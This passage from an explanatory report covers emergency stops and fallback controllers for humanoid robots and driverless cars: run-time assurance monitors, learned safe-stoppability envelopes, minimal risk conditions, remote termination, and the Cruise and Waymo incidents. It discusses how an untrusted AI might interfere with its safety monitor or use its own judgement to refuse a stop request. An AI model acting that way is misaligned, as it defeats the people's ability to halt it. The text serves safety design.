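$$v = \sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.81 \times 1.7} \approx 7 \text{ metres per second}$$

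That is about 25 kilometres an hour. A real robot bends and may fall more slowly, but a person standing next to it would have little time to move.

No published ISO standard covers this hazard for industrial robots. According to *Robotics*, ISO's proposal for a new standard, the existing one for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, the one for industrial robots doesn't deal with the risks of robots moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in factories. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a talk for the standards organisation ASTM International, ranks stability as the top safety concern with humanoids.

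The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. It applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and leaves out robots that people ride, wear or steer entirely by remote control. A second part will cover how companies fit the robots into their sites. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, said the project won approval in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that she expects publication around May 2028. In mid-2026 ISO was still consulting on the committee draft, so the requirements may change.

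Manufacturers are trying their own solutions, and a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in 2026 describes several. The German company Neura Robotics makes a two-legged robot that weighs about 80 kilograms. Its founder, David Reger, said that after a fault such as an unresponsive knee, the robot tries to recover its balance, and if it can't, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. Folding up would keep the head from swinging out in a wide arc. A buyer should ask whether the robot can still fold up in a category 0 stop, which cuts power to every motor at once, because the collapse may rely on the motors.

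Dexmate, in California, avoids the problem by putting long arms on a wheeled base, with the battery and electronics low down. Its co-founder says the robot "will not fall", which should be true as long as the load and reach stay within limits. Agility's robots already work in a car-parts factory, inside a Plexiglas cage.

### Should the emergency-stop rule bend?

ISO 13850 itself provides a good argument for allowing a different kind of stop. It requires that an emergency stop not create additional hazards. Cutting power to a heavy robot can satisfy the rule on stop categories but violate this one if the robot falls on the person who pressed the button. The standard also exempts machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce, and standards for a particular type of machine take precedence over it. ISO proposed 25785-1 as such a standard, so its committee could legitimately allow a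 different stop, such as standing still with the power on.

The committee may not need to go that far. If the robot kneels or sits and then loses power, that is an ordinary category 1 stop, and Boston Dynamics already offers something close to it on Spot. The dispute is about cases where the robot can't get down because a joint has failed, a person is where it would kneel, or the system that keeps it balanced is itself the problem.

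The last of these is the best reason not to relax the rule. Somebody who presses the button knows only that the robot is doing something wrong. If the same AI chooses the robot's movements and keeps it upright, a powered stop leaves an 80-kilogram robot under the control of the system that the person has just decided not to trust. A separate, simpler balance controller would answer much of this objection, but some of the industry seems to be moving the other way. Nvidia announced a safety system for humanoids in 2026, and its robotics director, Amit Goel, said in the same article that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange information often. This exchange could help the robot choose a better moment to stop, but it also makes it harder to show that a fault in one system can't affect the other.

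Two further arguments in the article are weaker than they look. Wei Ding of Noble Machines says humanoids can make work safer by replacing people who work near toxic chemicals and heavy machinery, but that is a reason to use them where there are no people, which a fence allows. Humanoids have only just begun to enter workplaces, so the manufacturers' statement that they know of no serious injuries or deaths is little evidence of what would happen with thousands of them beside people.

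On balance, the emergency-stop rule should allow a humanoid to lower itself under power if a controller independent of the AI does the lowering and the power goes off after a fixed time, whether or not the robot is down. People should still stay farther away than the robot can fall until its manufacturer has shown that a fall won't seriously injure them. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that means more than 1.7 metres, since it may stagger a step or two first or have its arms raised. People would need to keep this distance under any emergency-stop rule, because a flat battery or a broken knee can also bring the robot down.

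## Triggering the stop while it can still succeed

A humanoid robot that lowers itself before its power goes off can do so safely only from some positions. Kneeling is easy from a balanced stance with empty hands, but the same routine may tip the robot over if it is in the middle of a step and holding a heavy box out in front. A tester who has watched it kneel fifty times from a standing start knows little about what will happen when someone presses the stop button while the robot is less stable.

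### The safe-stoppable envelope

Whether a stop will work depends on both the machine's condition and the fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it will, because no brakes could stop it in that distance. With weaker brakes, a crash becomes unavoidable farther from the wall.

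Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, turn this into a definition. Take a condition *x* of the machine, meaning its position, speed and so on, and start the fallback from there. Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that the fallback reaches a safe end within a set time and does no harm on the way. The **safe-stoppable envelope** contains every condition in which that probability is at least α:

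$$E_\alpha = \{\,x : V(x) \ge \alpha\,\}$$

Somebody has to choose α, and a higher value gives a smaller envelope. The safe end can be a motion instead of a standstill. For an aeroplane, Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circle it can fly without hitting anything.

Suppose that a car has 60 metres of clear road ahead and that its fallback is to brake. The brakes take hold 0.5 seconds after the decision to stop, and then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. At speed *v*, the car covers 0.5*v* metres before the brakes act and *v*²/12 metres while they slow it, so the condition for stopping in time is

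$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{12} \le 60$$

which gives a *v* of at most 24 metres per second, or 86 kilometres an hour. The delay matters a great deal:

| Delay before the brakes act | Highest speed inside the envelope |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 26.8 m/s (97 km/h) |
| 0.5 seconds | 24.0 m/s (86 km/h) |
| 1 second | 21.5 m/s (77 km/h) |
| 1.5 seconds | 19.3 m/s (69 km/h) |
| 2 seconds | 17.4 m/s (63 km/h) |

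A slower computer or a phone call to a supervisor therefore shrinks the envelope for the same car on the same road. The envelope also depends on the fallback. If the fallback only switches off the engine and lets the car roll, losing 0.5 metres per second every second, the highest safe speed is 7.5 metres per second, or 27 kilometres an hour.

In this example a stop is certain either to succeed or to fail, so α has no effect. It matters once the grip of the road is uncertain. Suppose one road in a hundred is slippery enough to halve the deceleration. At 24 metres per second the stop then works 99 percent of the time, which is inside the envelope for α = 0.99 but outside it for α = 0.999. A buyer who wants the stricter value has to limit the car to 17.5 metres per second.

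### Run-time assurance, step by step

Knowing the envelope allows designers to use an AI controller that they don't trust. The method, called run-time assurance, puts a monitor and a switch between the AI and the actuators, and repeats the following steps many times a second:

1. The AI proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the condition of the plant one time step later if the actuators carry out that command.
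3. If the predicted condition is inside the fallback's envelope, the switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. If it isn't, the switch disconnects the AI, and the fallback controls the actuators instead.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the same rule as a single formula with two cases. The prediction in step 2 is easy to leave out and matters most close to the boundary. Suppose the car from the example is doing 23 metres per second, with 57 metres of clear road left, and the AI commands it to hold that speed. Stopping takes 55.6 metres, so the car is still inside the envelope, but a tenth of a second later it would have only 54.7 metres left. A monitor that checks only the current state would allow the command, and by its next check the car could no longer stop in time.

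The monitor also needs a way to locate the envelope's boundary. Engineers can calculate the boundary in advance for a simple plant, but for a complicated one the monitor may have to simulate the fallback from the current state in every cycle. Hobbs and colleagues note that longer simulations are more sensitive to measurement errors.

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on its F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicted a crash, took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The fallback is always this manoeuvre, which engineers could check in advance and pilots already knew from training.

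Designers also have to decide when the AI gets control back. If it resumes control as soon as the plant re-enters the envelope, the two controllers may alternate rapidly and wear out the actuators. Hobbs and colleagues call a system *latched* if the fallback keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval. Requiring that approval seems the right default when an AI has just tried to leave the envelope, provided that the plant can stay on the fallback while someone investigates the cause. This default also fits ISO's rule that resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine.

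### What designers must prove, and what they needn't

Run-time assurance goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues proposed in 1994 so that engineers could test new, complicated controllers on dangerous equipment. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which the organisation wrote mainly for drones, makes this division of trust explicit. The AI need not pass the usual approval process for aircraft software. The parts around it must: the one that checks incoming data, the monitor, the switch and the fallback. Designers of the braking car would have to show that:

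- the brakes stop the car from every condition that the monitor counts as inside the envelope;
- the monitor detects the approach to the boundary early enough, including the time its sensors and the switch take;
- the switch works when the AI has crashed, frozen or started sending nonsense;
- the fallback is ready at any moment and depends on nothing that the AI produces.

Developers don't have to show that the AI drives well or explain how its neural network reaches its decisions. This is a large advantage for those who retrain their models often. Hobbs and colleagues say that the proof doesn't get harder as the AI becomes more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when the AI changes. The 2021 edition of the ASTM standard is also meant to let designers upgrade the untrusted part after approval with few changes to the approval.

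ASTM defines the system's coverage as the conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and a fallback can deal with it. The standard's guarantee applies only in those conditions, so designers must keep the aircraft within them.

A bad AI can also undermine a good fallback by triggering it too often. Suppose a fallback fails once in every 1,000 uses. If the AI triggers it once a year, designers can expect a failure about once in 1,000 years. If a new version triggers it every day, they can expect one in less than three years, even though the fallback and its proof are the same. ASTM advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor main controller. A contract should therefore also limit how often the AI may trigger the fallback and require a fresh review if the rate rises after an update.

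### Keeping the AI away from the safety functions

The proof fails if the AI can interfere with the monitor. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, separated the two on a single computer chip with a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into virtual machines with their own memory and processors. One virtual machine ran the neural network under Linux, while the other read the sensors, ran the monitor and the safe controller, and sent commands to the motors.

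Nesti and colleagues first tried this on a pendulum that a motorised arm must keep upright. The monitor calculated how close the pendulum was to the edge of the region from which the safe controller could recover it, on a scale from 0 at perfect balance to 1 at the edge. At 1 it switched to the safe controller, and it returned control to the network only when the value had fallen below 0.1. The monitor also checked that the network's commands were arriving on time, so a frozen network would trigger the switch too. The slowest of 10,000 commands took 3.98 milliseconds, which barely fit within the 4-millisecond control cycle. To save time, they left out the one-step prediction, but warned that other designers should allow for it. They saw no problems in their tests, which they attribute partly to a cautious estimate of the region.

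They also built a small rover that drives itself down a corridor. Its monitor measured distances with a laser scanner and lowered the speed limit as a wall or obstacle got nearer, down to a full stop that a person had to acknowledge. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They then doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack. The monitor cut the speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor.

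The small zones at the rover's sides weaken the separation. The researchers kept them small because larger ones would have stopped the rover constantly in a corridor two metres wide, and considered them sufficient because the network can't command more than 1 metre per second. But that limit is a property of the network, which they had declared untrustworthy, and the simulated attack removed it. The shared chip is another weak point, since a fault in its power supply could disable both the AI and the fallback. Three of the paper's authors hold shares in the company that makes the hypervisor.

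### Learning the envelope of a humanoid

The envelope of a walking robot can't be calculated by hand, so Sun and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, trained a neural network to estimate it for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The robot had to carry an object from a conveyor cart to another place and put it down. The fallback brought the robot to an upright stance with both feet on the ground and its arms in a standard position.

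To find out which conditions were safe, the researchers took moments from normal runs and started the fallback from each one in a simulator. They labelled a moment safe if the robot reached the stance without falling or hitting anything, and unsafe otherwise. They then trained the monitor to predict this label from the robot's condition. Their method, PRISM, collected more examples from the parts of a run where the monitor made the most mistakes. The monitor caught 87.9 percent of unsafe conditions with about 7,300 examples collected this way, and 78.3 percent with a similar number spread evenly.

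How cautious the monitor is depends on a threshold. Sun and colleagues tried several on simulated data with equal numbers of safe and unsafe conditions:

| Threshold | Unsafe conditions caught | Safe conditions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.38% | 62.05% |
| 0.51 | 96.46% | 88.32% |
| 0.53 | 94.05% | 93.58% |
| 0.57 | 81.52% | 98.86% |

By the paper's definition, the robot should stop whenever its estimated chance of a safe stop falls below α, so a higher α should catch more unsafe conditions. In these results, a higher threshold catches fewer, probably because it was applied to a score for danger rather than safety. An engineer who used the 0.47 from the results in the written rule would get a much less cautious monitor than intended.

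In a separate test, the monitor detected 88.8 percent of unsafe conditions under the simulator's usual settings, but only 74.7 percent when the researchers raised the floor's friction. With more friction, the feet can't slide a little during a sudden stop, so the robot may tip over instead. The monitor's training data included few or no falls of this kind. Most of its unsafe examples were of a robot standing still while its arms hit something.

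Sun and colleagues tested the monitor on five new runs of the physical robot, in which it caught 94.1 percent of unsafe conditions and recognised 70.0 percent of safe ones. They recorded the robot's condition during each run and simulated the fallback from there, as they had for training, rather than stopping the real robot. The 94.1 percent therefore measures how well the monitor matches the simulator's results for a real robot's movements. If the simulator models the floor incorrectly, the monitor can match it perfectly and the robot can still fall.

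No part of PRISM has been proved correct in the sense used in run-time assurance. The monitor is a neural network, and the fallback is a trained controller that Sun and colleagues assume works well. The final stance also needs power, so it is a safe state but not a safe stopped state. Under the present rules on emergency stops, the robot would still have to get down and lose power. The experiment is nonetheless useful for finding out where a fallback fails, which a manufacturer would want to know long before anyone certifies the robot.

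### Does 99 percent accuracy amount to SIL 2?

Sun and colleagues go further, saying that catching over 99 percent of unsafe conditions "fundamentally satisfies" the requirement for safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2), one of four levels engineers use to grade safety functions. For a function needed only occasionally, SIL 2 means it fails less than once in every 100 times it is needed.

The 99.38 percent figure covers only the monitor, while level 2 applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor to the safe end. If the monitor works 99.38 percent of the time, and the sensors, switch, motors and fallback together work 99 percent of the time, the whole function works 98.4 percent of the time. It then fails about once in 62 uses, which is too often for level 2. The 99.38 percent figure also comes from the simulator, at the most cautious threshold in the table. On the recorded runs of the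 physical robot, the monitor missed 5.9 percent of unsafe conditions, or about one in 17.

The monitor checks the robot repeatedly, so if it misses a problem at one check, it may catch it at the next, and the stop may still succeed. But a monitor developed without data from high-friction floors will probably make the same mistake at each check, so designers can't treat the checks as independent chances to catch the problem. To show how reliably the stop works, they would need to run the complete stop many times, on floors and with loads that weren't used to develop the monitor, and count how often it fails.

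### The price of stopping too often

A cautious threshold also produces needless stops. At the most cautious setting, the monitor would treat 38 percent of safe conditions as unsafe. At the most permissive setting, 0.57, it would still misclassify 1.14 percent of them. One run of the robot lasts about 7,500 steps, perhaps 70 percent of them safe. Checking every step at that error rate would raise about 60 false alarms per run, and one is enough to stop the robot. Designers could require several alarms in a row before acting, but that adds delay and shrinks the envelope. Sun and colleagues leave connecting the monitor to a switch for future work, so their results don't show whether the robot could finish its job under supervision.

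They consider false alarms minor compared with a destroyed robot. That is reasonable for a single robot in a laboratory, but a stop is also a manoeuvre that can go wrong. If the monitor keeps stopping the machine unnecessarily, people will disable it. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers ranked their requirements accordingly: first do no harm, then do not interfere, then prevent collisions.

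In a 1995 study of how late an automatic recovery should start, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery wouldn't annoy pilots if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an attentive pilot would already have pulled up by then. Designers of cars that brake for pedestrians could run a similar test with experienced drivers, though passengers may want a larger margin than fighter pilots do.

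The trigger's sensitivity should depend on how much harm a needless stop does. A lift door that reopens when nobody is there wastes a few seconds, so its sensor can be very cautious. ASTM recommends writing the acceptable false alarm rate into an aircraft's specification. Buyers of other machines should do the same, because a supplier held only to a detection rate can always meet it by stopping the machine too often.

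### When no fallback works

Sun and colleagues sampled examples evenly from simulated normal runs, and in 28.7 percent of them the fallback would have failed. The monitor found most of the danger while the robot was picking up or putting down its object. So even when nothing is wrong, the robot spends a good part of its time in conditions where its emergency stop would probably make its arms hit something. A perfect monitor that kept the robot inside the envelope might never let it pick up the object. The robot needs a better fallback, such as one that first draws the hand back along the path it came in on.

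Adding fallbacks helps because the machine needs only one that works. Hobbs and colleagues describe an air-collision avoidance system that considers nine manoeuvres. The monitor can wait until only one still works and then use it, which reduces needless interventions. When several fallbacks are available, ASTM requires an order of priority, such as lowest risk first.

If the machine is already outside every envelope, the best command depends on the plant. At 25 metres per second, with 60 metres of clear road, the braking car can't stop in time, but it should still brake because it will then hit the obstacle at about 27 kilometres an hour instead of 90. For a robot with its hand inside a conveyor, starting the standard fallback may be the worst choice, and holding still or finishing the movement may do less damage. Sun and colleagues suggest a separate recovery controller that would bring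 the robot back into the envelope before stopping it, but they haven't built one.

An emergency stop can't wait for that, because somebody may press the button at any moment and for any reason, including because the AI is the problem. A shutdown requirement should therefore ensure that at least one fallback can succeed from any condition the machine is in during normal work. If part of the job makes this impossible, the requirement should keep people out of the machine's reach during that part and specify what the machine does if somebody presses the button anyway.

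## Choosing where a driverless vehicle should stop

Almost any car can brake to a standstill, so stopping a car rarely fails in the way that stopping a humanoid does. Where the car stops matters more, because a car stopped on a railway crossing is in more danger than one in a parking bay.

### What a minimal risk condition promises

Carmakers and regulators mostly use the definition of the minimal risk condition in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. J3016 defines the condition as a stop that either a user or an automated driving system may carry out to reduce the risk of a crash. It has no entry for the *minimal risk manoeuvre*, the driving that brings the vehicle to that stop.

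Other documents differ mainly on who does that driving:

| Document | What it defines | Who brings the vehicle to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | The condition | A user or the automated driving system |
| ISO 21448, on hazards from systems that work as designed | The condition | Not specified |
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | The manoeuvre | The system, automatically |

A contract that cites ISO 21448 leaves open whether a person, the AI or a separate braking unit has to make the stop. If the AI itself may be the problem, the best choice is a separate unit, like the Safe Halt function in the research vehicle of Stolte and colleagues.

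A minimal risk condition can still be too risky to count as a safe state, because "minimal" means only the least risk available in the circumstances. The J3016 definition also covers only the risk of a crash. A car stopped across the entrance to a fire station may be unlikely to crash, but it could still cause serious harm by delaying fire engines.

How strict the term is depends on whose limitations count as "circumstances". The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal to split the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best that the automated driving system can achieve given its own faults. The *expected* condition is the best that a working system could achieve given the state of the road and the rest of the vehicle. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is both. Suppose instead that a collision with a deer destroys the sensors,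 so the car can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may then be the attainable condition, but the expected condition is still stopping on the shoulder, so the driving system has failed even if it reaches the attainable one.

Without this distinction, the promise is circular. J3016 separates Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, from Level 4 systems, which can always reach a minimal risk condition themselves within the conditions they were built for. If a minimal risk condition is merely whatever the system can achieve, then a system that can only stop in its lane always achieves it, and every Level 3 system that stops when its driver doesn't respond becomes Level 4. The article admits a weakness in the proposal, which is that it is hard to say where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins, for example whether a brake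 actuator is part of the AI. A buyer can avoid most of this dispute by naming the place to stop for each type of road and listing the mechanical faults and road conditions that excuse the car from reaching it.

### Four ways to end the trip

Stopping in a better place generally requires more of the car's abilities, and a car that needs to stop may have just lost some of them.

| Where the trip ends | Sensing | Steering | Braking and power | Risk that remains |
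|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the current lane | The road ahead, and ideally behind | Enough to follow the lane | A few seconds, then a parking brake | Traffic from behind, a blocked lane |
| On the shoulder | Also the next lane and the shoulder itself | Full, for a lane change | Perhaps half a minute | Passing traffic, people getting out |
| Off the road, at an exit or car park | Nearly everything, including junctions and pedestrians | Full | Several minutes | The fault getting worse on the way |
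| At the destination, driving slowly | Everything the route needs | Full | The rest of the trip | A second fault with nothing left in reserve |

**Stopping in the lane** is the least demanding option. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of a standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, divides it into a straight stop and an in-lane stop, which it treats as the two simplest types. The danger is that another vehicle may hit the car from behind. Suppose two cars travel at 50 kilometres an hour with a gap of one second, or 14 metres, between them. The front car brakes as hard as it can, at 8 metres per second squared, and stops after 12 metres. The driver behind brakes equally hard but needs 33 metres in total, including 1.5 seconds of reaction time. Only 26 metres are available, so the cars collide. If the front car brakes at 4 metres per second squared instead, the driver behind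 has 38 metres and stops in time.

Some of Brettin's colleagues had earlier simulated a similar situation, in which a remotely driven car loses its radio link on an urban road and brakes in a straight line. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that this fallback can be unsafe. Brettin and colleagues go further and argue that a stop made without any analysis of the surroundings should not be called a "minimal risk manoeuvre", because any manoeuvre might happen to end well.

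**Stopping on the shoulder** takes the car out of traffic, if it can detect the shoulder and what is coming up beside it. *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, suggests this for a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway. It suggests an immediate halt for a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). The shuttle can't detect what is ahead, and stopping from low speed endangers few people behind it.

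**Leaving the road** is best for traffic and usually for the passengers, but it takes time. A car braking from 100 kilometres an hour at 4 metres per second squared needs power for about seven seconds, while one driving two kilometres to the next exit at 60 kilometres an hour needs it for two minutes. J3016 gives the example of a car that loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup to reach its minimal risk condition. The backup's capacity limits where the car can stop, so the specification should state that capacity in minutes.

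**Finishing the trip in a degraded mode** can be part of reaching a minimal risk condition under SAE J3016. A Level 4 system may enter a "limp-home mode", with limited speed or steering, and continue as far as the depot before reaching that condition. SAE's example is a car whose faulty brake pulls it to the left. The system corrects for this and keeps driving in limp-home mode until it can stop. This is sensible when the fault is well understood and stays the same, but unwise when the system has detected a problem without identifying it.

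If the automated driving system fails completely, none of these options remains. J3016 then relies on a *failure mitigation strategy*, in which the vehicle itself makes a controlled stop in its path. SAE doesn't count the result as a minimal risk condition. Buyers should still ask for this function, because it is the only stop described here that doesn't need the AI.

### Handing over to the person in the driver's seat

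A Level 3 car can also hand the driving back to the driver. UN Regulation 157 governs systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a *transition demand*, a warning to the driver to take over. The system must keep driving in the meantime and make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't take over, the system may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. The car then switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe fault in the car or the system, it may start this manoeuvre at once.

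The regulation first allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour, and an amendment raised this to 130 from January 2023. The distances grow accordingly:

| Speed | Distance in the 10 seconds | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

The system therefore has to recognise a situation it can't handle from half a kilometre away, or be able to cope with whatever it meets in the meantime. For events it can plan for, such as the end of the motorway, the regulation requires the takeover demand to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching them. A crash scene beyond a bend may leave less than ten seconds. The driver is also allowed ten seconds to respond, and someone who has been reading may take the wheel before they understand the traffic.

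A handover to a person withdraws authority from the AI, and people still disagree about how it should work. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to the UN's newer rules on automated driving, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The system would reduce its control gradually as the person took over, and could take control back if the car wasn't being driven safely. A person would count as ready only if they were in a position to operate the controls and had responded appropriately, since touching the steering wheel is little proof of readiness. If the person didn't take over in time, the car would fall back to a stop.

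Under one proposal, for features that don't need a driver, the system would start to hand over on request only if it judged that the person was available to drive. This would protect a passenger who presses the button half asleep. It would also let the AI use its own judgement to refuse to be switched off, when the passenger may be pressing the button because that judgement is bad. A reasonable compromise is to let the system check the person before it hands over the steering, but never before it obeys a request to stop. A passenger who isn't fit to drive could then still end the trip.

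### When the help is somewhere else

The person who helps a driverless car is usually in an office. J3016 classifies advice like that given by Waymo's remote staff as *remote assistance*, separate from *remote driving*, in which the person steers and brakes over the radio link. A British paper of October 2026, also on GlobalAutoRegs, adds remote fleet management, which is only observing the vehicles, and *remote termination*, which disables the automated driving features until somebody lifts the order.

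Remote termination is the closest thing to a kill switch for a driverless car. But another British paper lists it, alongside collisions and faults, as one of the reasons for a car to go to its stopped condition. The order withdraws the AI's authority to continue the trip, but something on board still has to drive the car to a stop. If the same AI does that driving, stopping the car depends on the AI following the order.

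Remote help can also leave a vehicle unable to stop safely in the situations where people most want to use it. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that reaches a construction site its software can't handle and calls a remote operator. The operator starts guiding it through, but the connection fails halfway. Because the software wasn't built for the site, the car may then have no way to choose a safe stop. It might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

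The proposed solution is to assume that the radio link can fail, because nobody can guarantee that it won't. Remote operation should be allowed only where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, using a system built for that purpose. Safety after a lost connection then depends on the car, which the manufacturer can test, rather than on the mobile network. However, this rules out some of the places where remote help would be most useful, unless the car's fallback improves.

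### A fallback that misread the collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, it travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 miles an hour (11 kilometres an hour) before it stopped again.

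Cruise and General Motors commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, published in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is a sensible response to a minor side impact, and the car did what its designers intended for that case. One of its cameras was still capturing the woman's legs, but the software didn't recognise that she was there. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that a collision of some kind had occurred and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

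The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the vehicles weren't safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The dispute was largely about the second movement, because the department said Cruise had not shown it that part of the video. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video for regulators, probably with connection problems, but hadn't told them about the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

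The table above ranks the shoulder as a better stopping place than the lane, and the Cruise car tried to improve its position accordingly. The ranking assumes that the car has a correct picture of what is around and beneath it. A collision is strong evidence that it doesn't, because a car with a correct picture would usually have avoided the collision. After any contact, the car should therefore stay where it is until a person has looked, with exceptions for places such as railway crossings. Under this rule, a car that has only run over a traffic cone will also block the lane, but the delay is usually a few minutes, while moving with someone under the car can kill them.

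*Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that EU rules already allow a fully automated vehicle to leave a minimal risk condition only after the system's own checks or an operator, on board or remote, confirm that the cause has gone. This rule might not have helped in San Francisco. The car was still on its way to a minimal risk condition when it first stopped, so it is unclear whether that stop would have counted as one. The system had also misread the collision, so its own check would probably have repeated the mistake. After a collision, the confirmation has to come from someone who can see under the car.

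### A fallback that suited one car

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire caused a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco at its peak and put out traffic lights across the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at or near the dark junctions and added to the congestion.

Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the power cut caused a surge of requests, and some cars waited in the street for an answer. Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to park, and returned them to its depots in waves. It later gave the cars more information about power cuts so they would need to ask less often. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had called Waymo's chief executive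 to ask for the cars to be taken off the streets. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, said it was looking into the incident.

Requesting help from a person when in doubt is a good fallback for a single car. It failed here because the same event caused hundreds of cars to request help at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 500 cars and 20 remote staff, who each need one minute per request and so can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request once every five hours, and the staff receive fewer than two a minute. In a power cut, each car sends a request after every ten minutes of driving. The staff can then answer each car only once every 25 minutes, so it drives for ten minutes and stands still for 15. At any moment, about 300 cars are standing in the street, most of them only because they are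 waiting for a free member of staff.

Avoiding the queue would take about 46 staff, more than twice as many, and the company would hardly ever need that many. It is cheaper to give the cars a second fallback that doesn't depend on an answer. For instance, a car that has waited a minute could turn away from the junction and look for a parking space. The British paper on remote support suggests that the UN might write requirements for how a car behaves when expected remote help doesn't come.

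If a regulator orders an operator to switch off its fleet's AI at once, and each car responds by stopping in its lane, the cars will block the city's streets. A safety defect may justify that, but a shutdown requirement should normally let the operator bring cars in by area, require it to keep junctions and hospital routes clear, and state how many cars may stand in traffic lanes at the same time. Testing one car at a time won't show whether the operator can do any of this.

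### What the new UN rules ask of a fallback

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two documents with largely the same technical content, because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. Global Technical Regulation 26 takes effect only through national law. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, says that each signatory is expected to start adopting some or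 all of it, and to give written notice if it finds that it can't.

The rules rename the stopped condition a *mitigated* risk condition, which is more accurate because it doesn't imply that no better option existed. They also divide automated features by whether they need a person to fall back on. A feature that needs one must verify that the person is ready before it hands over. If nobody responds, the car must go to a mitigated risk condition by itself, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. A feature that works without such a person must always be able to reach that condition by itself.

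The rules specify when a car must stop but let the manufacturer decide how and where. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The example locations are a lane, a shoulder, the far end of a motorway exit and the nearest parking space, which together cover almost every option in the table above. SAE wanted the guidance to make clear that features with and without a fallback person must both aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026).

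The aim is hard to enforce, though. In April 2026, SAE pointed out that the draft required manufacturers to report when a car failed to reach the condition, but not when it reached it in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other road users on the way (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). The draft also didn't define "unsafe place". Under those rules, the Cruise car's attempt to pull over might not have counted as a failed fallback if it had reached the kerb, although the injury would presumably have been reportable as a crash. In September, Britain still listed how to define the condition, how to assess its risk and what duties follow it as open questions.

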